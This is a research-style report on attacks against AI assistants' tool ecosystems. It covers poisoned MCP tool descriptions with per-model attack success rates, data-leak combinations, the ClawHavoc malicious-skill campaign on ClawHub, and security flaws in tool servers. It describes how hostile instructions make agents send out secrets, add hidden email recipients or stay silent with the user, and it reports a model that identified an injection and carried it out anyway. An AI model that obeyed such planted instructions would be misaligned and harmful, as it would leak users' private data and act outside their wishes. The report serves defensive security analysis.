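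Each assistant had access to a file containing a planted secret, and the researchers ran a server that recorded any attempt to contact it. They counted an attack as successful if the assistant actually sent a hostile tool call or contacted that server. Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the completed tests, and the success rate varied greatly between models.

| Model | Attack success rate, July 2026 |
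|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

The planted secret demonstrably reached the recording server in 255 tests, or about 2.8% of those completed. This stricter figure probably understates the danger. In about half of the successful attacks, the model called a tool on the hostile server, which the researchers had programmed only to log the call, whereas a real attacker would have programmed it to send the data onward.

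The choice of framework mattered much less than the choice of model. Nine of the 12 set-ups had overall attack success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, and none of the 12 inspected tool descriptions for hostile text. One framework had a lower rate, 16.6%, largely because it refused to load two tools with the same name, which happened to block 14 of the scenarios.

Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports about such weaknesses to four organisations, which rejected all five. LangChain, which makes the most widely used of the frameworks, replied that its library was supposed to pass descriptions on unchanged. Microsoft replied that an attacker would already have to control the tool server, and that the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes such servers as trusted. A few weeks before the July tests, Microsoft had told customers in its guidance to review tool descriptions and treat every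 server as a supply-chain risk. Microsoft's two positions are consistent if customers are responsible for deciding which servers to trust, but someone who installs an add-on at home is poorly placed to do that.

### Whether newer models resist better

Benchmarks from 2025 suggested that the problem might get worse as models improve. In MCPTox, switching on Qwen3's reasoning mode raised the attack success rate at all four model sizes, for example from 14.0% to 41.8% on the 8b version. The rate was 14.9% for GPT-3.5-turbo, an older, fairly weak model, and 61.8% for GPT-4o-mini. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025), which covered ten assistants, 405 tools and 2,000 attacks, also found stronger models more vulnerable. Both papers attributed this to stronger models being better at following instructions and using tools, which also makes them better at carrying out hostile instructions.

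The July 2026 results show that this is not inevitable. Anthropic's three newest models in the test had rates below 2%, compared with 14.5% for Sonnet 4.5 and 12.5% for Haiku 4.5, both from the previous generation. Among Mistral's models, the newer Large 3 was about twice as vulnerable as Large 2. Shaikh and Montaruli think the most likely explanation is the effort a company puts into safety training, which fits the pattern better than model size or age.

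A low attack success rate can also mean that a model is bad at using tools. Attacks on DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 70.9% of the time in MCPTox and 3.6% of the time in the later test. The two tests used different scenarios and counted different things, so they can't show that R1 improved. Shaikh and Montaruli didn't measure how often each model completed its task when nobody was attacking it, so some apparent resistance may have been failure to complete a multi-step task.

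The evidence for Opus 4.8 is stronger because it stated its reasons. It explicitly refused in 223 of 530 tests, citing the poisoned description, while every model in MCPTox refused in less than 3% of cases. But recognising an attack doesn't guarantee a safe response. Sonnet 5 failed only ten times, and in four of those it identified the instruction as a prompt injection and then carried it out.

Smaller experiments on WebMCP, a new protocol through which websites offer tools directly to assistants, were less encouraging. In *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) added a hostile tool to a web page and described it as a normal step in the user's task. The attack's average success rate was 74% on two older models and 59% on three newer ones.

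| Model | Success of a hostile description |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from Claude. The small rise from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 may be due to chance, since the test used only four tasks, but it isn't evidence of progress. The results also varied widely with the details of the experiment. In one experiment, the models used the hostile tool 87% of the time when a label declared it "read-only". In another, with a different tool name and all four tasks, a similar label worked 6% of the time. The tool's name probably contributed to the first result.

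Using a better model did not protect against another attack that Lee and colleagues tried. When a hostile script registered its own tool under a trusted tool's name before the real one had loaded, all five models used the fake tool every time. Each model saw only one tool with the expected name, so nothing showed that it was fake. In their test, software that checked where a tool came from reduced the attack's success rate to zero.

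The best recent models resist known forms of tool poisoning much better than the models of 2025 did. This may not extend to new forms, because Shaikh and Montaruli drew most of their scenarios from published techniques and gave every model the same ones, so a company could have trained its models on similar texts. They also did not test Opus 5 or any later model, and they did not let an attacker adjust a description after seeing it fail.

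When Shaikh and Montaruli ran the whole test twice, 93.5% of the combinations gave the same verdict both times. A 1.5% success rate therefore probably means that most poisoned descriptions nearly always fail and a few work fairly reliably on a particular model, rather than that each has a small chance on every request. An add-on developer who can test descriptions in private only has to find one that works.

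### Harmless tools in dangerous combinations

An assistant can also leak data when none of its add-ons is malicious. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three ingredients of such a leak: access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker might have written, and a way to send information out. When all three are present, an attacker can write text that instructs the model to fetch the private data and send it out.

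Access to private data, exposure to hostile text and the ability to communicate with outsiders are each fairly safe without the others. An assistant that reads private files but can't communicate with anyone outside can't leak them, and one that reads hostile web pages but has no private data has little to leak. A user can make an assistant dangerous through a series of reasonable decisions, such as adding a file tool, then a web-search tool, then a messaging tool.

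Sometimes a single add-on exposes the assistant to text from strangers, gives it access to private data and lets it send that data out. Willison's example is GitHub's official tool server, which let an assistant read public bug reports, open private code and propose public changes to a project. Anyone could file a bug report telling the assistant to copy private material into a public proposal. A mail add-on that can read and send messages has the same combination, since any stranger can write to the user.

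Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found this kind of leak since 2023, including ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Slack. The companies fixed almost all of them quickly, usually by closing the route through which data could leave. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode works in a similar way. But a company can close only the routes it knows about, and a user who attaches a new messaging tool opens another. Willison advises users to avoid the combination entirely. This is safe, but many people want an assistant that reads mail, searches the web and sends replies.

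Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, estimated how many existing tools could be used in such a leak. They divided the attack into three stages: the assistant takes in hostile text from outside, collects private data and sends it to the attacker. Of 12,230 tools on 1,360 public servers, 1,062 (8.7%) could be used in such an attack. They were spread across 370 servers (27.2%). Most of these tools are probably harmless in normal use.

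The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of add-ons. If *n* add-ons share a context, each can influence *n* − 1 others. Influence from a calculator to a mail tool is different from influence in the opposite direction, so the number of possible one-way influences is:

*n*(*n* − 1)

Each add-on could influence every other, so five add-ons have 5 × 4 = 20 possible influences, and 20 add-ons have 380. Someone who attaches eleven plugins in an evening, like the users Composio describes, creates 110. Removing one add-on from a set of 20 eliminates 38 of the 380, the 19 influences it could have on the others and the 19 they could have on it.

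The formula counts opportunities for attack. If only one add-on out of 20 is hostile, it has 19 possible targets, and many of those may be of no use to it. The count matters mainly for review, because a store can examine 20 add-ons one at a time and find each acceptable without knowing which ones a particular user will combine. Even a reviewer who checked all 380 pairs could miss a leak that needs three tools, one for each of Willison's ingredients.

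### How often attackers do this

Nearly all of the evidence so far comes from researchers who attacked their own test systems. Published demonstrations greatly outnumber confirmed cases of criminals using a poisoned description against a real user. Microsoft's unnamed observations are the main public exception. A sceptic can fairly argue that security companies have an interest in the threat being taken seriously, and that criminals may prefer ordinary malicious code because it works the same way every time.

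*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) provides the best population-wide figure, which supports the sceptic. It found no overt poisoning in 14,353 scanned servers. However, the scan searched for patterns of suspicious wording, which Kraishan acknowledges cannot judge meaning. It also recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 code repositories collected, so many descriptions may not have been inspected.

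Shaikh and Montaruli ran their 45 attack scenarios through a pattern scanner that looked for commands, encoded text and unusual length. It rejected 20 and missed 25, which either placed the hostile text somewhere other than the description or disguised the wording. An attacker who expected a scan would presumably use one of those methods. But some disguises that get past the scanner also stop the attack from working on the model. Instructions written in invisible characters, for example, failed in all 209 tests. Text that passes a scanner as normal documentation and still makes sense to a model is more worrying.

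Scanners also raise false alarms. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports an automated audit that listed tool-poisoning findings on 47 of 414 internet-facing servers, or about 11%. These findings are not confirmed attacks, so they don't necessarily contradict Kraishan's result. Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions (7.2%), mostly because they mentioned another tool for a legitimate reason. If each harmless description independently had that chance of being flagged, about 31% of harmless servers with five tools would have at least one false alarm. The audit used a different scanner, so this doesn't explain its 47 findings, but it shows that a rate of 11% is compatible with very few real attacks.

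The lack of confirmed cases is also weaker evidence than it would be for ordinary malware. A victim of a poisoned description may see a correct answer and a log full of permitted actions, and in Microsoft's scenario the default settings trigger no alarm. An investigator who finds the text must still establish its purpose. Expedia's instruction to handle every travel question, for example, was advertising but worked by the same mechanism as an attack.

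Crude poisoning is probably rare in the public registry, but the frequency of better-disguised poisoning is unknown. Hostile tool results probably deserve at least as much attention as poisoning. Zhao and colleagues point out that most research on malicious servers assumes the user will install one, which they consider hard to achieve in practice. An attacker who sends an email or files a bug report can skip that step, because the user has already installed the legitimate tool that will read it.

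## Malicious skills in public stores

There are few confirmed cases of poisoned tool descriptions, but security researchers have confirmed hundreds of malicious skills. Most of these skills delivered ordinary malware to people's computers. So far, this supports the sceptic's guess that criminals prefer code that works the same way every time, although they still needed written instructions to get that code running.

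### Why a skill can carry malware

The main file in a skill is a page of instructions that the assistant reads to learn how to do a task and that the user may read to find out how to set the skill up. An attacker can use these instructions to tell the assistant to forward a document or to tell the user to install a program. The attacker can also include a script in the skill that steals passwords by itself.

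Timing also helps the attacker. As Guo, Jia and colleagues point out in *MalSkillBench* (2026), a malicious software package usually acts when a programmer installs or loads it, whereas a malicious skill acts while the assistant is working on the user's request. Reading a password can then look like setting up a login, and collecting files can look like gathering background for the task.

When an assistant runs on the user's own computer, a skill's scripts usually run with the user's rights and without the kind of enforced permissions list that limits a Chrome extension, so they can generally read any file the user can. Running scripts in a sandbox on the provider's servers avoids much of this danger, but the worst known outbreak involved an assistant that people ran on their own machines.

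Malicious skills are also easy to write. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares writing one to writing a phishing email, since an attacker may need only persuasive prose, not programming skills.

### ClawHub in early 2026

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that can use the files, programs and online accounts on its owner's computer. It became popular very quickly in early 2026, under three successive names. Its store, ClawHub, let anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old publish skills, according to *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese security company Antiy.

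The first malicious skill in Antiy's timeline appeared on 27 January and was disguised as a trading bot. Three more followed over the next two days. On 31 January, seven accounts uploaded 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from a single account.

Koi (2026), another security company, made the problem public on 1 February. Its researcher Oren Yomtov had an OpenClaw assistant that regularly installed skills from the store, and nobody knew who was vetting them. Yomtov used the assistant to help audit all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and checked every finding. Koi reported 341 malicious skills, about 12% of the store, and attributed 335 of them to what appeared to be one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

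The campaign's skills imitated tools people were likely to want. They included 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube utilities and 17 skills that claimed to connect the assistant to Gmail, Google Calendar and other Google services. Another 29 had names similar to "ClawHub", to catch people who mistyped it. Many skills had names that differed only in a few random characters at the end, so the 335 listings represented far fewer distinct products.

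The documentation for these skills told users to first install a helper program, which was the malware. Windows users got a download link, and Mac users got a command to paste into a terminal. Antiy found manuals of 500 to 700 lines, probably written by AI, that made the request look routine. Antiy also suggests that technically skilled people fell for this sort of trick because they were wary of strange email attachments but used to installing extra components to get AI tools working.

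On Macs, the malware was Atomic Stealer, which its makers rent to other criminals for $500 to $1,000 a month. It takes saved passwords, browser data, chat sessions, documents and the keys that programmers use to log in to servers, and it can steal from more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. Antiy reports that it also showed a fake request for the user's system password. The Windows malware recorded keystrokes and captured credentials.

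Koi found six malicious skills outside the main campaign. Three relied on a different fake helper program, and two gave an attacker remote control of the computer. The sixth posed as a weather tool and stole the file where the assistant kept its keys to paid AI services.

Sources differ on who installed the helper program. Koi and Antiy mostly describe a person following the instructions, while Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes the assistant carrying them out in a later case. Both are possible. Training a model to resist hostile instructions can help when the assistant would run the command, but it doesn't protect a user who reads the manual and runs the command personally. A sandbox around the assistant wouldn't confine a program the user installed this way either.

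### The store's response

ClawHub's operators removed malicious skills by hand and announced the removals in an advisory on 3 February. OpenClaw's founder, Peter Steinberger, added a way for users to report a skill, and the store automatically hid any skill that three people had reported. The Hacker News (2026) reported that ClawHub also began checking every published skill with VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service.

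The clean-up missed some skills. On 5 February, Antiy could still reach 60 malicious packages from one account. At about the same time, the security company Snyk examined 3,984 skills from major marketplaces. Its *Technical Report* (2026) lists at least eight confirmed malicious skills that were still available on ClawHub when the report was published.

ClawHub was also growing too fast for anyone to check by hand. It listed 3,498 skills when Antiy wrote its report and more than 10,700 on 16 February. That day, Koi raised its total of malicious skills to 824. Some of the newly found skills were disguised as security scanners.

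Unit 42 studied the store from February to May 2026, after the scanning had started, and found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Fadilpašić (2026) reported the findings on 25 June in *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online*.

Two of the five posed as assistants for TradingView, a charting service for traders. They used the same fake prerequisite as ClawHavoc but delivered a different password stealer from a new server. A third delivered Atomic Stealer from a server still in use more than three months after researchers had exposed it. Removing a listing from a store was therefore a limited setback for attackers, because the infrastructure behind it kept running.

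The remaining two skills contained no conventional malware. One, money-radar, offered advice on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges to people in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Its instructions required the assistant to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website before answering any question, and always to use the links that earned the publisher a commission.

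Commission links are normal when the reader knows about them. Unit 42 objected that the skill generated the recommendation as well as the link, so a user who wanted expert advice got advertising. The skill resembles the 2023 Expedia plugin, whose description covered every travel question, but here the publisher could profit from where someone put their savings. A malware scan is a poor test for such a skill because the skill can work without any harmful file on the user's computer.

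The other skill, letssendit, instructed assistants to send cryptocurrency to its operator's wallet to jointly launch a new token. The operator would buy first, at the lowest price, and could sell once outsiders mistook the automated buying for real demand. Unit 42 called this fraudulent but didn't report how many assistants took part or how much they sent.

OpenClaw's operators deleted all five skills and banned the accounts. Unit 42 did not say how many skills it examined, so its result can't show how many malicious ones remained, even though five is a small number for a store of that size.

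### A search of 98,380 skills

ClawHub is only one source of skills. In January 2026, Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from two other registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, which list skills from public GitHub repositories without vetting them.

The researchers narrowed this collection in stages. They used software to search each skill's instructions and scripts for 14 suspicious patterns, and a language model to check the instructions for hostile commands that a simple search would miss. They then ran each of the 4,287 remaining candidates in a sandbox stocked with fake passwords and keys, and recorded what it read, changed and sent over the network.

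Legitimate skills may also need a password, so the researchers confirmed credential theft only if they saw a skill in the sandbox send the fake credentials to an outside address. The test runs flagged 762 skills, and two researchers independently reviewed each one. They confirmed 157 as malicious, about one in 630 of the skills collected.

The 157 skills contained 632 harmful features, an average of four each. These were the most common:

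| Behaviour | Instances | Share of all 632 |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching and running code from outside | 159 | 25.2% |
| Steering the assistant's decisions | 119 | 18.8% |
| Collecting passwords and keys | 112 | 17.7% |
| Sending data to an outside server | 86 | 13.6% |
| Overriding the assistant's rules | 39 | 6.2% |
| Leaking the conversation or other context | 35 | 5.5% |

One publisher produced 85 of the 157 skills from a single template, each imitating a different well-known brand. Those 85 skills contained 370 of the 632 harmful features, so the table reflects that publisher's methods more than those of attackers in general.

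About 84% of the harmful features were in the written instructions and fewer than 9% were in scripts. An instruction to download malware counts as part of the written instructions even though the damage comes from the program, so the 84% figure doesn't show that most attacks worked by manipulating the model.

The skills divide more clearly by what they tried to do. In 110 skills, the attacker fetched and ran outside code, usually to steal data, without trying to override the assistant's rules. Sixteen tried to override those rules without running outside code, mainly to control the assistant. Eight did both, far fewer than chance would predict.

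The skills that targeted the assistant show how an attacker can use access the user has already granted. One email skill told the assistant to add the attacker as a hidden recipient without asking or telling the user, an instruction that gave the paper its title. Another, for the workplace chat service Slack, forbade the assistant from asking the user questions.

A few skills used other methods. One sent the assistant's requests to a server the attacker controlled instead of to Anthropic's Claude models, so the attacker received every prompt and document. Another was an almost word-for-word copy of a legitimate skill for making presentations, but it also silently uploaded the user's files.

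The count of 157 is a minimum, because each test run lasted at most 60 seconds and some skills act only under particular conditions. Liu and colleagues checked 413 of the unconfirmed candidates and classified 1.9% as missed attacks. If the same share held for all the unconfirmed candidates, the count would rise by about 80.

But another 93.2% of the sample contained dormant triggers, meaning code or instructions that did not activate during the test. Such triggers aren't necessarily malicious, but if even a tenth of them were, the true total would be more than three times 157. The study is therefore much better evidence that these 157 skills were harmful than that the other 98,223 were safe.

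After Liu and colleagues reported the 157 skills, the registries removed or delisted all of them. This suggests that the findings were accurate and that the registries were willing to act, but it came too late to protect anyone who had already run one of the skills.

### MalSkillBench's 703 skills

Guo and colleagues built MalSkillBench to test software that detects malicious skills. They generated most of its 3,944 malicious examples themselves to cover many kinds of attack. Only the 703 skills they found in circulation are relevant here.

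The researchers started from skills that security companies had already reported, then looked for other skills by the same accounts and recovered deleted ones from the saved history of code repositories. Two security researchers read each skill and confirmed that it was malicious. The 703 malicious skills came from 50 ClawHub accounts, but two of those accounts had published 569 of them (81%).

Most of the skills in this collection (607, or 86.3%) also used the fake prerequisite from ClawHavoc. Guo and colleagues sorted the skills by purpose and found that 609 delivered malware, 33 stole credentials, 18 sent data out and 15 tried to gain greater privileges on the computer. About a third of the skills targeted cryptocurrency.

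Only 12 skills, or 1.7%, attacked the assistant itself. One set up a command that ran at the start of every later session, even if the user never used the skill again. Another rewrote the assistant's stated purpose and told it to recruit other assistants and collect their instructions.

The collection method probably exaggerates how concentrated the problem is. Anyone who starts with publicised campaigns and follows the accounts behind them will mostly find more of those campaigns. Attacks that use only instructions are also harder to notice, so fewer of them would have appeared in the original reports.

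The generated examples offer some separate evidence that ordinary malware is easier to make work. When Guo and colleagues tested attacks they had built, 94.5% of the code-based attacks passed, compared with 75.8% of those that used only instructions. The second figure overstates how well instructions work, because an instruction passed even if the assistant recognised it and refused. An attacker who wants the same result on every computer therefore has good reason to choose code.

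### Why the totals disagree

By the end of 2026, published counts of malicious skills ranged from 76 to more than 3,000. Most of the differences come from when the researchers looked, which skills they searched and how much proof they required.

Counts of malicious skills on ClawHub depended heavily on the date, since one account could add hundreds of skills in a day. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) reports more than 230 from 27 January to 1 February. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026), published on 2 February, reports hundreds. Antiy's total had reached 1,184 by 5 February, partly because it included packages that the store had already deleted. One account had published 677 of the 1,184, and another had published 390.

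The security company ESET conducted the largest search, examining about 900,000 skills in the first half of 2026. It classified about 25,000 as suspicious and more than 3,000 as directly malicious, according to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026).

| Source | What it searched | Malicious skills | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, January | 98,380 skills in two registries | 157, confirmed in a sandbox and by two reviewers | 0.16% |
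| Koi, 1 February | All 2,857 skills on ClawHub | 341 | 11.9% |
| Antiy, to 5 February | ClawHub's past and present packages | 1,184 packages | No total to compare with |
| Snyk, February | 3,984 skills from major marketplaces | 76 confirmed malicious payloads | 1.9%, if each skill had one |
| Koi, 16 February | More than 10,700 skills on ClawHub | 824 | About 7.7% |
| ESET, first half of 2026 | About 900,000 skills | More than 3,000 | About 0.3% |
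| Guo and colleagues | Reported skills and others linked to them | 703, confirmed by two reviewers | No total to compare with |

The share of skills that Koi found to be malicious fell from 11.9% to about 7.7%, although the count more than doubled, because the store grew faster. The February share was also much higher than anything Liu and colleagues found, which makes sense because they collected skills from registries that indexed existing code, while ClawHub was in the middle of a bulk upload. Unit 42 cites a higher early figure from the security company Bitdefender, which found malicious payloads in about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it had analysed.

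Snyk's numbers depend heavily on the definition of a malicious skill. Snyk examined 3,984 skills, and its technical report lists 76 confirmed malicious payloads, but the headline of its announcement gives 1,467. The larger number is about 37% of the skills examined, and the same headline reports prompt injection in 36%, so this number probably counts skills that a scan flagged for some reason. According to the report, 13.4% of the skills had at least one critical security issue, but a careless developer can cause such an issue without meaning any harm.

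The number of malicious skills found also depends on the detector. In tests by Guo and colleagues, VirusTotal recognised 99.3% of the real skills that delivered malware but only 9.1% of those that stole credentials directly. Someone who relied on VirusTotal alone would conclude that nearly all malicious skills deliver malware, partly because it misses most of those that steal credentials directly.

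More recent counts are hard to combine with the earlier ones. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (October 2026) refers to the company's analysis of 35,878 submitted skills in the third part of its *From Automation to Infection* series. Submissions to a malware scanner aren't a random sample of any store, since people are more likely to submit files that worry them and a store may submit its whole catalogue. The share of malicious skills in that collection would therefore not be the share a user encounters when browsing a store.

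*Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026), published in November, covers a study by the security company Acronis. The study's total may include skills from the January and February campaigns, so it isn't by itself evidence of a second wave. Adding it to Koi's 824 or Antiy's 1,184 could count the same skills more than once.

The evidence best supports a severe but concentrated outbreak on ClawHub early in the year, with malicious skills making up well under 1% of the much larger collections. Even the lower figures amount to thousands of malicious skills across the ecosystem. Most of the companies that produced the counts sell protection against such threats, which gives them a reason to favour broad definitions, but university researchers using stricter methods also found deliberate theft.

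### From listings to victims

A malicious listing shows that someone attempted an attack. It takes almost no effort to create, and 28 nearly identical auto-updaters count as 28 listings even if nobody opens them.

Downloads are better evidence of exposure. The 60 packages that Antiy could still reach had 14,285 downloads in total, or about 240 each on average. But researchers and automated systems also download skills, one person can download the same skill repeatedly, and a publisher can inflate the count to make a skill look popular.

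TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, from August 2026, reports 1.7 million downloads for one family of skills. Zenity Labs, the security group behind the research, found that attackers had copied skills and later added code that stole credentials. Some people may have downloaded a copy while it was still harmless, so the download figure doesn't show how many of the victims mentioned in the headline there were.

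Installing a malicious skill doesn't always lead to an infection. Fake prerequisites, the most common attack on ClawHub, worked only if someone or something also installed the helper program. If the user ignored that step, or antivirus software blocked the program, the skill was useless but no passwords were stolen. A skill that contains its own harmful script needs no such step and can act the first time the assistant uses it.

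The share of listed skills that are unsafe does not measure the risk to any one user. Snyk told readers that a skill they had installed in the past month had a 13% chance of containing a critical flaw, which would be right only if people chose skills at random. People install popular skills far more often than obscure ones, and attackers try to imitate the popular ones, so the real chance could be higher or lower.

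Confirmed victims are the hardest thing to find in the record. Koi names none, and Unit 42 gives no count. These gaps are not good evidence that few people lost anything. Someone whose wallet is emptied a week after they install a YouTube tool may never connect the two events, and someone whose password is copied may not notice, because the original is still there.

The evidence that the attacks could work is much stronger. Liu and colleagues watched skills send fake credentials to outside addresses. When Koi contacted the server behind one skill, the server returned a command that would have given the attacker control of the computer. Atomic Stealer is an established criminal product, and attackers kept using one of its servers for months after researchers published its address.

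The documented harms are the public distribution of working malware, thousands of downloads of malicious packages and the theft of planted credentials in tests. The number of people who lost passwords or money is unknown. Antiy advised OpenClaw users to remove malicious skills and change all the passwords and keys connected to the assistant, because copied credentials can still work after a skill is deleted.

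## Security flaws in honestly written tool servers

A developer who means no harm can still write a tool server with a flaw that gives an attacker control of a user's accounts or computer. Chrome's "benign-but-buggy" extensions pose the same problem, but less limits the damage from a tool server, because a hijacked server on the user's machine can usually do whatever the user can.

### Four common mistakes

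Outsiders can reach a faulty server in two ways. A remote server has an internet address, and if it doesn't check who is calling, anyone who finds the address can use its tools without going through an assistant. A local server normally has no such address, but an outsider's text can still reach it through the model, which writes the inputs to the server's tools and may copy them from a stranger's email. So the developer has to treat every input as untrusted, even when the user is honest.

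| Mistake | What goes in | What the server should check | What an outsider gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| No authentication | A tool call from anyone who can reach the server | Who is calling, and whether that caller may use the tool | The server's tools and any accounts it is signed in to |
| Input passed to a shell | Text that becomes part of an operating-system command | That the text can act only as data, such as a file name | The ability to run programs on the server's machine |
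| Unrestricted file access | The location of a file | That the file really lies inside the folder meant for the task | Private files, including passwords and keys |
| Unrestricted web requests | A web address | That the address is one the tool has a reason to visit | Internal pages and credentials that only machines on the server's network can reach |

A shell is a program that runs text as commands. Suppose a document conversion tool builds a shell command by inserting a file name the model supplies. Someone who controls that name may be able to add their own command. The developer can prevent this by passing the name to the converter as a separate argument, without using a shell.

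Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, collected 53 reported flaws in 45 open-source servers. In 27 of them, an attacker could turn input into an operating-system command, which is known as command injection. Nine gave access to files outside the intended folder, six allowed unauthorised access and three allowed unrestricted web requests. These proportions partly reflect what researchers chose to look for, and command injection is an old problem with well-known tests.

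### Live servers in July 2026

For *Exposed by Design*, independent researcher Nicolás Padilla searched the open internet for tool servers. Padilla gathered possible addresses from eleven sources, including code repositories, tool-server directories, public records of web certificates and search engines for internet-connected machines. A program then tried to open an MCP session at each address. Padilla ran four rounds between 15 and 24 July 2026 and found 640 different working servers.

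Padilla tested 414 of the servers by sending inputs that would reveal a flaw without collecting private data, then checked the more serious results by hand. Padilla found 68 flaws to report to the developers. In one, a document server's search box passed text straight into a database query. In another, Padilla inferred that a server could reach its cloud host's credential service because the reply took 11.9 seconds instead of 0.3. That is weaker evidence than a returned credential, since a failed request can also take a long time.

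The best-known result is that 380 of the 414 servers (91.8%) had no OAuth layer. Some of the 380 used an API key or a fixed token instead, so not all of them were open to anyone. Padilla counted fully open servers separately in the round of 21 July, when 106 of 464 (about 23%) let a caller run tools without any credential.

The selection of servers also raised the 91.8% figure. Padilla left out servers that answered the opening request with an authentication error, so a server that was properly secured throughout was unlikely to be among the 414. The rate for all remote servers is probably lower.

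Padilla also counted 687 tool instances that offered shell execution with no access control, identified largely from their names and descriptions. A server can offer several such tools, so the number of dangerous servers was much smaller. In the largest round, 41 servers, or 9% of those found, were rated critical, which Padilla describes as having unauthenticated shell execution. Some may have run commands in a disposable sandbox, which would limit the harm. On an ordinary machine, a stranger could run programs without exploiting any other flaw.

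Of the 464 servers that answered on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) no longer answered about 72 hours later. Padilla attributes most of this to short-lived experiments, test deployments and developers' laptops going offline. A developer may put the same code back online at another address, so a server's disappearance does not mean it was fixed. Critical servers disappeared less often (9 of 41, or 22%), which suggests that people were relying on some of them for real work.

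The sample covers only internet-facing servers, and Padilla notes that most tool servers may run locally. The 640 servers are also a small part of the more than 21,000 remote ones that the internet-scanning company Censys estimated in May. Padilla did all the manual checking alone, so nobody has independently confirmed the 68 flaws as a group.

### What code scans find

Researchers can examine far more servers by reading their code. In January 2026, Kumar and colleagues downloaded 222 Python repositories with more than 100 GitHub stars each and ran automated scanners on them. The scanners produced 15,962 findings and found at least one recognised type of weakness in 191 repositories (86.0%). Missing authorisation checks made up 30.4% of the findings, exposure of sensitive information 15.9% and missing authentication 15.3%.

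Many of those findings may not be exploitable. A missing login check is serious on a remote server but often irrelevant on a local one, which only the user's assistant can call. Kumar and colleagues also used a language model to draft 54 of their search queries, then revised each until it ran without errors. A query that runs without errors can still return matches that aren't flaws.

About two-thirds of the 191 repositories fell into the study's "High" or "Very High" risk bands. The bands are relative, since Kumar and colleagues set the lowest-scoring repository at 0 and the highest at 100. If every developer halved their server's risk score, each server would stay in the same band.

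In *My Credentials, Please*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied file access using code scans and live tests on their own machines. They began with 21,097 listings from nine registries and obtained scan results for 4,292 servers. The scan flagged 2,818 of these (65.7%) for possibly failing to confine file access.

The researchers then ran selected servers with a fake credential planted outside the folder each tool should need. They counted a tool as vulnerable only if the attack worked without a sandbox, a normal request worked inside one, and the same attack failed inside it. They confirmed 150 cases, and in 144 of them the tool accepted an undisguised file path.

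An earlier step found 787 servers that could handle files although their main purpose was something else. This was only a reason to look more closely, because such file handling isn't always a violation. A note-taking server, for example, may need to save its notes.

| Source | What the researchers examined | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Exposed by Design* | 414 live servers on the internet | Servers without OAuth | 380 (91.8%) |
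| *Exposed by Design* | The same 414 servers | Flaws confirmed by hand | 68 |
| Kumar and colleagues | Code from 222 popular Python repositories | Repositories with at least one scanner finding | 191 (86.0%) |
| Huang and colleagues | Code from 4,292 servers | Servers with a possible file-access flaw | 2,818 (65.7%) |
| Huang and colleagues | Selected servers run on test machines | Vulnerable tools confirmed by running them | 150 |

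The 91.8% and the 86.0% measure different properties of different servers. A code scan covers parts of a program that no attacker can reach, and it misses protections added outside the program, such as a login page that a company puts in front of the server. A live test takes those protections into account but finds only the flaws its inputs trigger.

Dividing the 150 confirmed cases by the 2,818 flagged servers doesn't give a valid rate either, because Huang and colleagues tested only selected candidates and counted tools, not servers. They also used a language model to help decide which files each tool should need, and did not measure how often that judgment was right. The 150 cases are good evidence that the problem is fairly widespread, but the share of servers that are vulnerable is unknown.

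### Recorded flaws and their repairs

Two of the flaws that Huang and colleagues describe were in Anthropic's Git server, which lets an assistant manage the history of a code project. Both are listed in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

CVE-2025-68143 was a flaw in the tool that creates a new repository. The tool accepted any location the user's account could write to, including the folder where a programmer keeps login keys. Once that folder was a repository, the server's other tools could return its contents as ordinary project files. The developers removed the tool in version 2025.9.25.

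CVE-2026-27735 was a flaw in the tool that adds files to a pending change. The tool did not check that the files belonged to the project, so a private file could enter the project's records and appear when the assistant asked to see the changes. Version 2026.1.14 fixed this by adding files through Git's own program, which refuses files from outside the project. Huang and colleagues recovered planted credentials from an earlier version, but they report no attack on a real user.

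The two flaws need different checks. Confirming that a file lies inside the repository would have stopped the attack on the file-adding tool but not the one on the repository-creating tool, because by then the private folder was the repository. Someone who reviews each tool separately could easily miss this.

The Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* describes its reference servers, which include the Git server, as educational examples that are not ready for production. This is fair warning to developers who read it, but developers copy examples, including the mistakes in them.

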